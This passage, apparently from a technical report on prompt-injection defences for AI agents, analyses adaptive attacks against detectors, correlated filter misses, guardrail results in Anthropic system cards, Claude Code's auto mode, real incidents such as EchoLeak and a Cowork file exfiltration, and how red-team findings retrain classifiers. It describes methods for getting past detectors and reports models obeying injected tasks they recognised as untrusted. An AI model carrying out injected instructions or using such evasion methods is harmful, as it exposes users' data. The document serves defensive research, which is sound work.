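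The 20-point increase on Qwen3-4B overstates how much adaptation weakened the defences. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because adaptive attacks are expensive. They chose those 40 from cases where a simple attack had already worked on the undefended agent. The highest attack success rate against the undefended agent also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, so about half of the increase could come from easier cases or generally stronger attacks.

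Average success rates are more informative here because the undefended agent's average barely changed. The table shows the averages for Qwen3-4B across five types of static attack and six adaptive methods.

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Prompt Guard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
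| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.9% |

PIGuard stopped nine-tenths of the static attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it gave no measurable protection against the adaptive ones. A team choosing a defense from the static results alone would have rated PIGuard slightly above MetaSecAlign.

RETA, He and colleagues' own method, trains the agent's model to consider, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request. Even the most effective of the six attack methods succeeded in only 7.5% of cases. This is promising because the model's reasoning refers to the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. But that attack method had only 200 attempts per case, and a bigger search or a few hundred motivated people might find more attacks that work. In some of the successful attacks, the model recognised the injected task as untrusted but carried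 it out anyway.

### Hiding the scores

In Nasr and colleagues' test, the search that defeated the four detectors received each detector's score as well as its verdict. A company that runs its own detector can hide both, so the attack may succeed less often against a service that does.

Results from He and colleagues suggest that hiding a detector's scores isn't enough to stop attackers who adapt. One of their six methods followed the design of Nasr and colleagues' search but had no access to detector scores. It used the conversation, the agent's tool calls and whether the attack had worked. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded in 50% of cases against PIGuard, 57.5% against Prompt Guard and 57.5% with no defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded in 35% of cases with or without PIGuard and 25% against Prompt Guard.

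The difference between these figures and Nasr and colleagues' doesn't show how much secrecy helps, because the models, the cases and the number of attempts all differ. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require running the same search on the same cases, with and without access to the scores.

An outside attacker sees less of the email assistant than attackers saw in this test. They can't see its tool calls and usually learn only whether the price list arrives, so searching for a working attack on the live system is slow. But they can practice elsewhere. If the assistant is sold as a product, they can buy an account and send messages to their own mailbox. If its detector is publicly available, they can download a copy and read the scores. Hiding the scores protects best when the company has trained its own detector and nobody outside can obtain a copy.

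### Two filters and their shared mistakes

Defenders can add another detector, but two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent.

Take 1,000 attacks. The first filter misses 100 of them. If the second filter's errors are independent, it misses 10% of those 100, which leaves 10 attacks, or 1%. But if both filters have trouble with the same wording, the second may miss 50 of the 100, or all of them. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

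0.1 × 0.1 + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, together they miss 3.7%. With a correlation of 1, they still miss 10%, so the second filter adds nothing. Some correlation is likely when developers train two detectors on the same public collections of attacks. Even the two different checks in LlamaFirewall shared some of their misses.

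These are averages over a list, and an attacker doesn't choose from a list at random. Even if the errors are independent and only 1% of candidate texts get past both filters, someone who tries 300 unrelated texts has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.99^300). An attacker who gets feedback can do better by keeping the texts that pass one filter and varying those. Once a text gets past both, the attacker can keep using it.

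A second filter can still help because the attacker's text must also change the agent's behavior, and wording bland enough to pass both filters may fail to do that. Filters that check different things should also share fewer mistakes. Two text classifiers may both pass the supplier's request because it is polite, but a rule against sending attachments to new addresses applies regardless of the wording.

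Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks also got past combined guardrails, but they give no figures for two detectors together. Their closest test combined PIGuard, a detector, with MetaSecAlign, a model trained against injections. The search succeeded in 64% of scenarios against both, 96% against MetaSecAlign alone, and 61% against PIGuard with ordinary Llama 3.3. In this test, training the model against injections added no protection beyond the detector's.

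### Many attempts at the same target

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, also assumes that attempts are independent, and it can be far off. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from the 4.7% rate, the formula gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some rival models had rates of up to 92% in Gray Swan's results.

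| Attempts | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Gray Swan's result | Example with two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% | 63.0% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts, but for 100 it predicts near-certain success when more than a third of the attacks still failed. The most likely reason is that scenarios differ. The last column assumes that in 63% of scenarios each attempt has a 7.46% chance of success, while in the other 37% no attempt ever works. The overall rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.46%, or 4.7%, and for *k* attempts it is

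0.63 × (1 − (1 − 0.0746)^*k*)

The two numbers in this example come from the results for one and 100 attempts, so only the result for ten tests the fit, which is accurate there to within half a percentage point. Other mixtures would fit as well. The resistant 37% might no longer resist after 1,000 attempts, and the curve would also flatten if later attempts were too similar to earlier ones.

The average of 4.7% therefore leaves out what a developer most needs to know, which is whether the email assistant's task belongs to the vulnerable group. In this example, an attacker who makes ten attempts succeeds 54% of the time against a task in that group and never against a task in the other.

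Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) found large differences of this kind in *Adaptive Adversaries*. In their benchmark, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender across 21 scenarios. An attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round. The 945 contests used simulated tasks, with no real tools or separate detectors.

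Opus 4.6 lost 25 of its 315 contests as defender. Seventeen of those losses came from two scenarios, and it never lost in 14 others. Opus leaked another user's password in 9 of 15 contests, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each did so once. Gemini accepted a paper because of a forged message from an authority figure in 8 of 15 contests, and the other two never did. Larger follow-up tests confirmed both weaknesses.

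A fix can also work against one attack and fail against another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. Forged-authority attacks went from 13 successes in 45 to none, but the password leaked 18 times in 45 with or without the paragraph.

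### Learning from failure

If Jain and colleagues had stopped after the first round, they would have reported attack success rates of 0% for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1% for Gemini. After 15 rounds the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising. (The conference abstract gives slightly different figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

This increase doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time, which is close to Gemini's result. A separate test on three scenarios is better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

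The team also saved the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The replayed messages worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. An attacker who first tests messages on a copy of the target therefore has a good chance against the real one, while testing on another model usually helps much less. But messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

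### What a detector still gains

Nasr and colleagues still regard detectors as a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks. PIGuard's result against static attacks supports this, and someone who copies an old injection from a website may not know how to revise it. But two other detectors helped little against the one static template in Nasr and colleagues' test. Model Armor reduced the success rate from 30% to 28%, and Prompt Guard reduced it to 26%.

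Detectors also make a skilled attacker work harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and between 21 and 46 with a detector. A program can easily send the extra queries in a laboratory, but they matter more if each one is an email to a real company, because every flagged message is evidence of the attack.

Suppose an attacker needs 46 attempts on the live email assistant, and the detector flags only one in five of them. If the flags are independent, the chance that it flags none of the 46 is 0.8^46, or about 1 in 29,000. The company would almost certainly have some warning before the successful attempt, provided that someone reviews the flags and isn't already overwhelmed by false alarms. An attacker can avoid this by rehearsing elsewhere and sending only the finished message. But if the rehearsal happens on the provider's own service, the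 provider can look for accounts that send themselves one suspicious message after another.

Rate limits slow the search in the same way. If the assistant reads at most five messages a day from any new sender, 46 attempts from one address take ten days. Attackers can use many addresses, so the company could also limit how many flagged messages can reach one mailbox before someone must review them. Reaching this limit should pause only risky actions, such as sending files, or an attacker could stop the assistant altogether by sending enough flagged messages.

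Hiding the scores is cheap by comparison, since the company can still record them for its own staff.

Linking attempts together may help more. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 31% of contests instead of 57%. An email assistant normally handles each message separately, so the guardrail would have to store that history itself. It could then, for example, lower its threshold for a mailbox that has just received several messages that scored just below it.

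## Results from deployed agents, with and without guardrails

A company that sells an agent can attack it with the guardrails off, then repeat the attacks with them on. The first run measures how well the model resists by itself, and the difference between the runs is what the guardrails add. Customers usually can't make this comparison. For example, Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files and browser, always has injection probes running, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, so only Anthropic can test it without them. Anthropic's system cards, the long safety documents that accompany its new models, include many of these comparisons.

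### The browser extension

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison for its browser extension in which an automated attacker tried and combined injection techniques already known to work. The rates below are per attempt and cover only attacks the model encountered.

| Model | No guardrails | Original guardrails | Improved guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
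| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

With Opus 4.5, the original guardrails stopped only about one in twenty of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while the improved ones stopped more than four in five. The improved guardrails also mattered more than the choice of model, since Haiku 4.5 with them was much safer than Opus 4.5 with no guardrails.

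These classifiers alert the model to a suspicious page, and the model is supposed to respond accordingly, rather than simply blocking the page. Rittenhouse and Johnson advised against relying on warnings, but the warnings seem to have worked fairly well here. Unlike a company that buys its model from someone else, Anthropic controls both the warning and the model's training. Anthropic also improved the classifiers and the warning at the same time, so the figures don't show which change helped more.

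### The results in one table

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 added tests of coding agents and of computer use, in which the agent operates a graphical interface. Both sets of tests used Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. "Off" and "on" refer to the guardrails.

| Model | Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, off | Successful attempts, on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
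|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 17.8% | 9.7% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | 10 | 0.49% | 0.08% | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding | 200 | 7.0% | 2.1% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.1% | 5.1% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
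| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |

A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. The 2026 figures are for models with extended thinking (step-by-step reasoning) switched on, except in Opus 4.6's browser row. Anthropic reported that guardrail test only with extended thinking off.

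The table's browser attack success rates without guardrails, 0.49% for Opus 4.6 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, come from different tests, so they don't show that the newer model is sixty times easier to fool. Opus 4.8 had scored near zero on the old test, so Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers to find new attacks in more complex web pages. Those attacks had a higher success rate, 50.7%, against the older Sonnet 4.6.

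Opus 4.6's failure rate in computer use depended heavily on the attacker. The model with extended thinking never failed against the original version of Shade in 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic then had Gray Swan supply a stronger version, which broke 78.6% of the scenarios. VentureBeat reported that the "same attack" that always failed in coding succeeded in a graphical interface. But Anthropic describes the stronger attacker only for computer use, so the change of attacker probably explains some of that difference.

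The perfect score in coding wasn't repeated in the May card either. Gray Swan trained a new coding attacker against earlier models, including Opus 4.6, and the attacker succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 60% of the scenarios. Anthropic warns against comparing these coding results with those in previous cards.

The number of attempts also varies, as do the guardrails. The first were classifiers that warn the model. Probes replaced them, and Opus 5 in the browser then combined probes with a check on actions. The reliable comparisons are between "off" and "on" in the same row, and between models that faced the same attacks.

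### Separating the model from the guardrails

In coding, switching to a newer model reduced successful attacks more than adding probes as a guardrail did. On the same attacks, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the success rate per attempt by 92%, from 7.03% to 0.56%. Adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut it by 70%, to 2.09%.

The probes stopped about the same share of otherwise successful attacks on Opus 5 as on Opus 4.8. They let through about 30% of the attacks that would have fooled Opus 4.8. The same share for Opus 5 would give a rate of 30% of 0.56%, or 0.17%, and Anthropic measured 0.18%. The attacks that still fooled the better model were apparently no harder for the probes to detect.

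Probes showed little sign of helping Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. With probes on, the attack success rate per attempt fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, though the rise is probably chance. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so a good result with Opus 5 doesn't guarantee one with Mythos 5.

The guardrails made a larger difference in the browser. Attackers succeeded in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and 71 against Mythos 5 without guardrails, and in none against either model with them. Mythos 5 had resisted the coding attacks about as well as Opus 5, so a model's resistance in one setting doesn't reliably predict its resistance in another.

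The guardrails were least useful in computer use. They lowered the success rate per attack attempt against Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%, but a persistent attacker did no worse, and broke one more scenario with the guardrails than without them. In that scenario, one of 200 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 200 without the guardrails. With Opus 5, every successful attack came from the same one of the 14 scenarios, with or without the guardrails.

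Anthropic doesn't explain why its guardrails help less in computer use. Part of the reason may be that some detectors are much weaker on screenshots than on text, as Zhang and colleagues found. That can't be the full explanation, because some of the browser attacks also reach the model through screenshots.

### No successes in 129 scenarios

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the last row of the table. The article adds that the zero rate applies only with Anthropic's strongest guardrails, and that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

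The bigger problem with the headline result is that the attacks were evidently developed against a different model. Anthropic wrote in May that the red-teamers had developed them against Opus 4.7 and then transferred them to the other models. The July card gives exactly the same unguarded results for Opus 4.8 as the May card, so the attacks were evidently the same and had not been adapted to Opus 5. Jain and colleagues found that attacks usually fail when moved to a different model. Someone who spent a week attacking Opus 5 itself, with its guardrails on, might well have found an attack that worked.

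Anthropic was still setting up a live contest of that kind for Opus 5 when it published the card. It had held one for Opus 4.8 in May, but without the Claude models' extra guardrails, so it tested only the models themselves.

The sample is also small. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those the agent will face, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

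Anthropic argues that its tests are in some respects harder to withstand than real attacks. The attackers in its tests know the scenarios and get many attempts, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for a private email assistant but weaker for a product like Cowork, which an attacker can buy and practise on.

The figures also don't show how often the guardrails interrupt legitimate work. In February, Anthropic reported that its updated browser guardrails had a false-positive rate 15 times lower than the old ones in production traffic, but it gave neither rate. A fall from 15% to 1% would prevent many interruptions, while few users would notice a fall from 0.15% to 0.01%. With the update, attackers broke three of 389 scenarios with Opus 4.6, compared with one before. That tradeoff seems reasonable if the old guardrails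 often interrupted people's work.

Anthropic made a similar choice in May. With guardrails on, Opus 4.8 resisted coding attacks slightly less well than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic defended as a better balance between robustness and false positives. But its injection tables don't give a false-positive rate or the share of ordinary tasks completed with guardrails on, so customers can't tell whether the guardrails make as many ordinary tasks fail as Zhang and colleagues' browser detector did.

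Anthropic chooses the scenarios and the attackers in most of these tests, so its results deserve some suspicion. But it has repeatedly switched to harder tests when attacks on its models almost never succeeded in the old ones. Each switch made its figures look worse, which suggests that it doesn't choose tests only to get good numbers.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a developer's computer. With ordinary permission prompts, the developer has to approve commands as the agent works. Auto mode makes these decisions instead. Probes check each tool output before the model acts on it, and a classifier blocks proposed tool calls that look dangerous. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, according to Willison. Opus 5 had the same combination of checks when it passed the 129 browser scenarios.

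Anthropic writes that an attack has to defeat the two layers independently. This is plausible because the layers examine different things, but Anthropic doesn't publish results for each layer alone on the same attacks, so outsiders can't check how independent they are. Some attacks can be stopped only by the probes, because an injection that only changes a summary gives the classifier no tool call to block.

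Part of the evidence for auto mode is Anthropic's study of 1,053 developers, of whom only 13.6% refused a dangerous command. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, so about 11 in 100 would get past it, compared with 86 in 100 past the developers. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how auto mode handles subtle ones. The two percentages also don't show how many harmless commands the developers or auto mode would have refused.

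Anthropic also commissioned a test from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The test is stronger because Anthropic couldn't have trained its models on these scenarios. However, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and the test made only ten attempts per scenario, far fewer than the 200 that Shade gets.

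The system could miss 11% of dangerous commands and still stop all 720 attacks because the 11% applies only once the model has proposed a dangerous command. Suppose the model obeys 1% of injections, the probes miss a third of those, and the classifier misses 11% of the ones the probes missed. About one attempt in 2,700 would then succeed, so a test with 720 attempts would probably record no successful attacks.

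In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said got Claude Code in auto mode to run malicious code about 80% of the time. A commenter on the forum Lobste.rs objected that this wasn't prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker. Willison agreed and called it an attack on the agent's environment.

The objection is right under the usual definition, so Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the 720 failed attempts. But the developer's computer runs the malicious code either way. An injection detector also has nothing to detect in an attack without instructions, so only the check on actions is left. In a few of Rehberger's runs, that check made things worse. Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

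Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He doubts that any version could catch a malicious software package if it appears in a project's instructions as a normal part of the work. He and Rehberger prefer to limit what the agent can reach, for instance by running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's passwords and private files.

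### What other developers publish

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the injection results that four developers had published.

| Developer and model | Injection tests | Settings covered | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, Shade and an internal browser test | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Internal test with known attacks | Connectors | No |
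| Google, Gemini 3 series | None | None | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo | Simulated agent tasks | No |

OpenAI gives a single score for connectors, which link a model to outside services such as email. The attacks were already known, so the score applies to static attacks. In a similar review early in the year, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published benchmark scores for the earlier GPT-5.2 but no comparison with guardrails on and off. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injection than its previous models but gave no attack success rates. Meta's LlamaFirewall paper does compare results with guardrails on and off, but the results come from recorded runs and static attacks.

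Google and OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing the results, so a missing figure doesn't mean that a product is weak. But a company choosing a model for its email assistant can't use the suppliers' own documents to compare them.

A shared benchmark helps a little. Gray Swan built one with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The organisers chose the attacks from a public competition because they worked on several models. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

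| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

The Claude models had no extra guardrails in this test, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some. That should have favoured Anthropic's rivals, so Anthropic's lead is probably real. The size of the lead is less certain, because the attacks are static and a model tends to do worse on attacks that people developed against it. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison for that reason.

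Benchmark figures can also change after publication. The Decoder reported Gray Swan's figure for Opus 4.5 as 63% after 100 attempts. Anthropic's February card, which corrects grading errors, gives 16.5% for indirect injections only, without extended thinking. The two figures may not cover the same attacks.

### Failures and survivals in the field

Researchers have found injection flaws in deployed products. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in one document could make Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, which could then spread them further. Microsoft had 144 days to prepare before he published, but according to Willison there was still no protection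 against the whole class of attack.

Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor (not the filter of the same name) used a planted document to make the agent send out a user's confidential files. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reports that the files left through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of permitted addresses. That list had the same kind of weakness as Claude's rule on web addresses.

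Each of these cases proves that an attack was possible, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many other attempts failed. In Irarrázaval's public challenge, all 6,000 attempts failed, but they all targeted one assistant with one secret.

The challenge provides little evidence about guardrails, because the defence that Willison describes consisted of Opus 4.6 and four written rules. The result also doesn't generalise to the model in other settings. In Anthropic's computer-use test, Shade's attacks succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios when the guardrails were off. Irarrázaval's assistant may have been in a situation that Opus 4.6 handles well, and thousands more emails to the same address wouldn't show how the model behaves in others.

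The volunteers were also easy to notice because they sent so much mail that Google suspended the assistant's account. Processing the mail cost Irarrázaval about $500. A criminal would want to succeed with far fewer messages.

The secret was easier to protect than most business data. One rule told the assistant never to reveal credentials in response to anything in an email, and an honest sender might ask for a price list but has no reason to ask for credentials. The challenge also didn't measure how much useful work the assistant could still do.

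## Turning red-team findings into better guardrails

Developers need to know which part of the defence failed before they change anything. Suppose a red team gets the price list out of the email assistant with a message that presents the file as a routine part of placing an order. Adding that message to the detector's training data would not fix the problem if the detector never received the message, or if it flagged the message and the assistant sent the file anyway.

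### Recording the run and finding the fault

The record should contain the email as it arrived, the text the detector received after decoding, the user's request, every score and threshold, the system's response to any flag, and each tool call with its arguments. It should also include the versions of the model and the detector. The team should record failed attempts too, because they show which wordings the defence already stops. A language model's behaviour varies between runs, so the team should repeat the successful message, perhaps 20 times, to learn how reliably it works.

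Ordinary logs seldom contain enough information for this. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, notes that when a poisoned tool output steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

The record can be a hazard if an agent reads it. Anthropic staff shared a working attack prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, before someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They then added a canary string, a unique piece of text that would alert them if an agent read the thread. The email assistant's red team should avoid sending its report to a mailbox that the assistant reads.

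With a full record, the developers can replay the attack one part at a time.

| Result of the replay | Likely fault | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The log has no score, but the detector flags the message when given it directly | The check never received the text | Move the check or fix the decoding |
| The score is just below the threshold | The threshold is too high for this attack | Lower it, or send borderline cases to a second check |
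| The score is low | The detector hasn't learned this kind of attack | Add training data |
| The detector flagged the message, but the file still left | The response failed | Fix the response |
| A genuine request has the same wording | The text alone can't settle the question | Add the user's request to the input, or use a deterministic control |

Testers who see only the assistant's output can't always tell whether the detector missed an attack or the system failed to act on the detector's flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which outsiders tried to get past Anthropic's filters on questions about weapons of mass destruction. One report seemed to have beaten the filters on every question, but the classifier had flagged the answers. A mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after a flag, so retraining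 the classifier wouldn't have helped. Developers can look for this fault without an attack by forcing the detector to flag a harmless message and checking that the assistant withholds it.

### A repair to the email assistant

Suppose the replay shows that the detector received the supplier's email and scored it 0.15. The developers take 40 successful versions of the message from the red team, label them as attacks and retrain the detector. They also train another version on broader data, with many kinds of attack and genuine supplier requests labelled as harmless. They test the original detector and both new versions at a threshold of 0.9 on messages they kept out of the training data. The numbers below are invented.

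| Test messages | Flagged by original detector | Flagged after training on found attacks | Flagged after training on broader data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close variants of the reported attack (100) | 12 | 94 | 88 |
| Older attacks (100) | 70 | 66 | 72 |
| Attacks that put a false account number in the summary (100) | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Genuine requests from suppliers (500) | 10 | 140 | 20 |
| Other harmless mail (10,000) | 20 | 60 | 25 |

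After training on the found attacks, the detector catches nearly all the close variants, as the top row shows. It also flags the reported message, though that proves little because the message was in its training data. But it misses 95 of the 100 attacks that change the summary, and it flags 28% of genuine supplier requests. If the company receives 1,000 harmless messages a day, 50 of them supplier requests, false alarms rise from about 3 a day to about 20.

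The developers could raise the threshold until the detector again flags only 10 of the 500 genuine requests. If it then catches 35 of the close variants instead of 94, most of the apparent gain came from treating supplier requests in general as attacks. Retraining a detector shifts its scores, so a comparison at the old threshold can overstate or understate the improvement.

The broader data produces a better detector, with about 4 false alarms a day, but 12 of the close variants still get past it. The developers therefore add a rule in ordinary code that holds any attachment sent to a new address until the user approves it, so none of the variants can send the price list to a new address without that approval. The rule has no effect on the false account number.

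A separate group then attacks the new design with full knowledge of it. On the second day, the group finds that the assistant will add a sender to the address book if an email asks it to, and the rule then stops treating that address as new. The developers remove the assistant's permission to edit the address book, and the group starts again. The test messages couldn't have revealed this gap, because the developers collected them before the rule existed.

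### Keeping the test separate

If a red team writes 140 versions of one message and the developers pick 100 of them at random for testing, the test mostly measures whether the detector recognises that message. Dividing attacks by author or technique is better. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the system's successor, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with techniques and text changes not used in training. Harmless mail should be divided with the same care, since messages from one supplier often share a template.

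A test set also becomes less reliable as developers use it to make choices. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their scores, and chose the weights that worked best on the test set. The combined results are probably slightly too good as a result, although equal weights did almost as well for the best pair. The email assistant's developers could avoid this problem by setting aside a final group of attacks and harmless messages and using it only after they finish the repair.

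Sharma and colleagues also recommend regression tests, which check whether a new version has become worse at something the old one could do. In the invented example, training on the found attacks lowered detection of older attacks from 70 to 66, a drop that would not show up in an overall average.

### Why the found attacks are not enough

The 40 messages in the example all mention an order, a price list and an attachment. The detector can learn to treat those features as signs of an attack, just as earlier detectors did with the word "ignore". It can't learn from these messages to detect a false account number.

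Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they used successful red-team attacks to train harmful behaviour out of a model. In preliminary experiments, the training didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers. Similar failures occur in agents, and He and colleagues blame them on narrow training data. Developers often build their training attacks from a few templates, and the trained model then copes badly when the same request is presented in other ways. This would help explain why Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks so often beat models trained against known injections.

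Generating thousands of attacks with a program doesn't necessarily solve this. If the program is rewarded only for success, it may find one wording that works and keep producing versions of it. In RETA, He and colleagues add a reward for variety. Their method keeps a dictionary of the strategies used in earlier attacks, and a new attack earns more if the dictionary doesn't already account for it. The program attacks a fixed model and stores every successful attack. The researchers then train RETA's agent on the stored attacks, but developers could also use such a collection to train a detector.

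Sharma and colleagues widened their training data by translating and paraphrasing examples and by applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. Detection generally improved as they added more transformations. They also used a language model to invent new attacks, but found that poor examples could make a classifier worse. They therefore advise checking that each generated attack works on a model without safeguards. For the email assistant, this would mean running every generated message with the guardrails off and discarding those that don't work. Sharma and colleagues caution that they didn't test all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

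Harmless examples matter as much as attacks. The training data needs genuine supplier requests that match the attacks in length, format and subject, much like the clean twins Kale and Vishwanath used for probes. Sharma and colleagues listed permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones, and describe the permitted list as essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests. That list included ordinary school chemistry, which shares much of its vocabulary with the forbidden subjects.

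### How red teaming changed Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers is the best documented case of red-team findings changing a guardrail's design. The classifiers block jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" describes permitted and forbidden content, and a language model generates training examples from it. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's answer as it was generated.

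Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours attacking a prototype. The participants knew how the system was built and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a subject. No method in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

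But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for commercial use. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and added more variety to the training data. A later version, with a constitution about chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, not this later version.

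Further red teaming found two classes of attack that exploited the division between the classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a forbidden request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that only someone who has read the request can understand it.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the input. They found that their standard input classifier could do this without special training. The main repair was to change what the classifier received, without teaching it to recognise each new disguise. The new classifier was also larger than the old output classifier, so part of the improvement may have come from its size.

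They then reduced the computation needed by using a cascade of two classifiers, and finally used a probe for the first stage. The table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. It shows computation relative to that of the separate classifiers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
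|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
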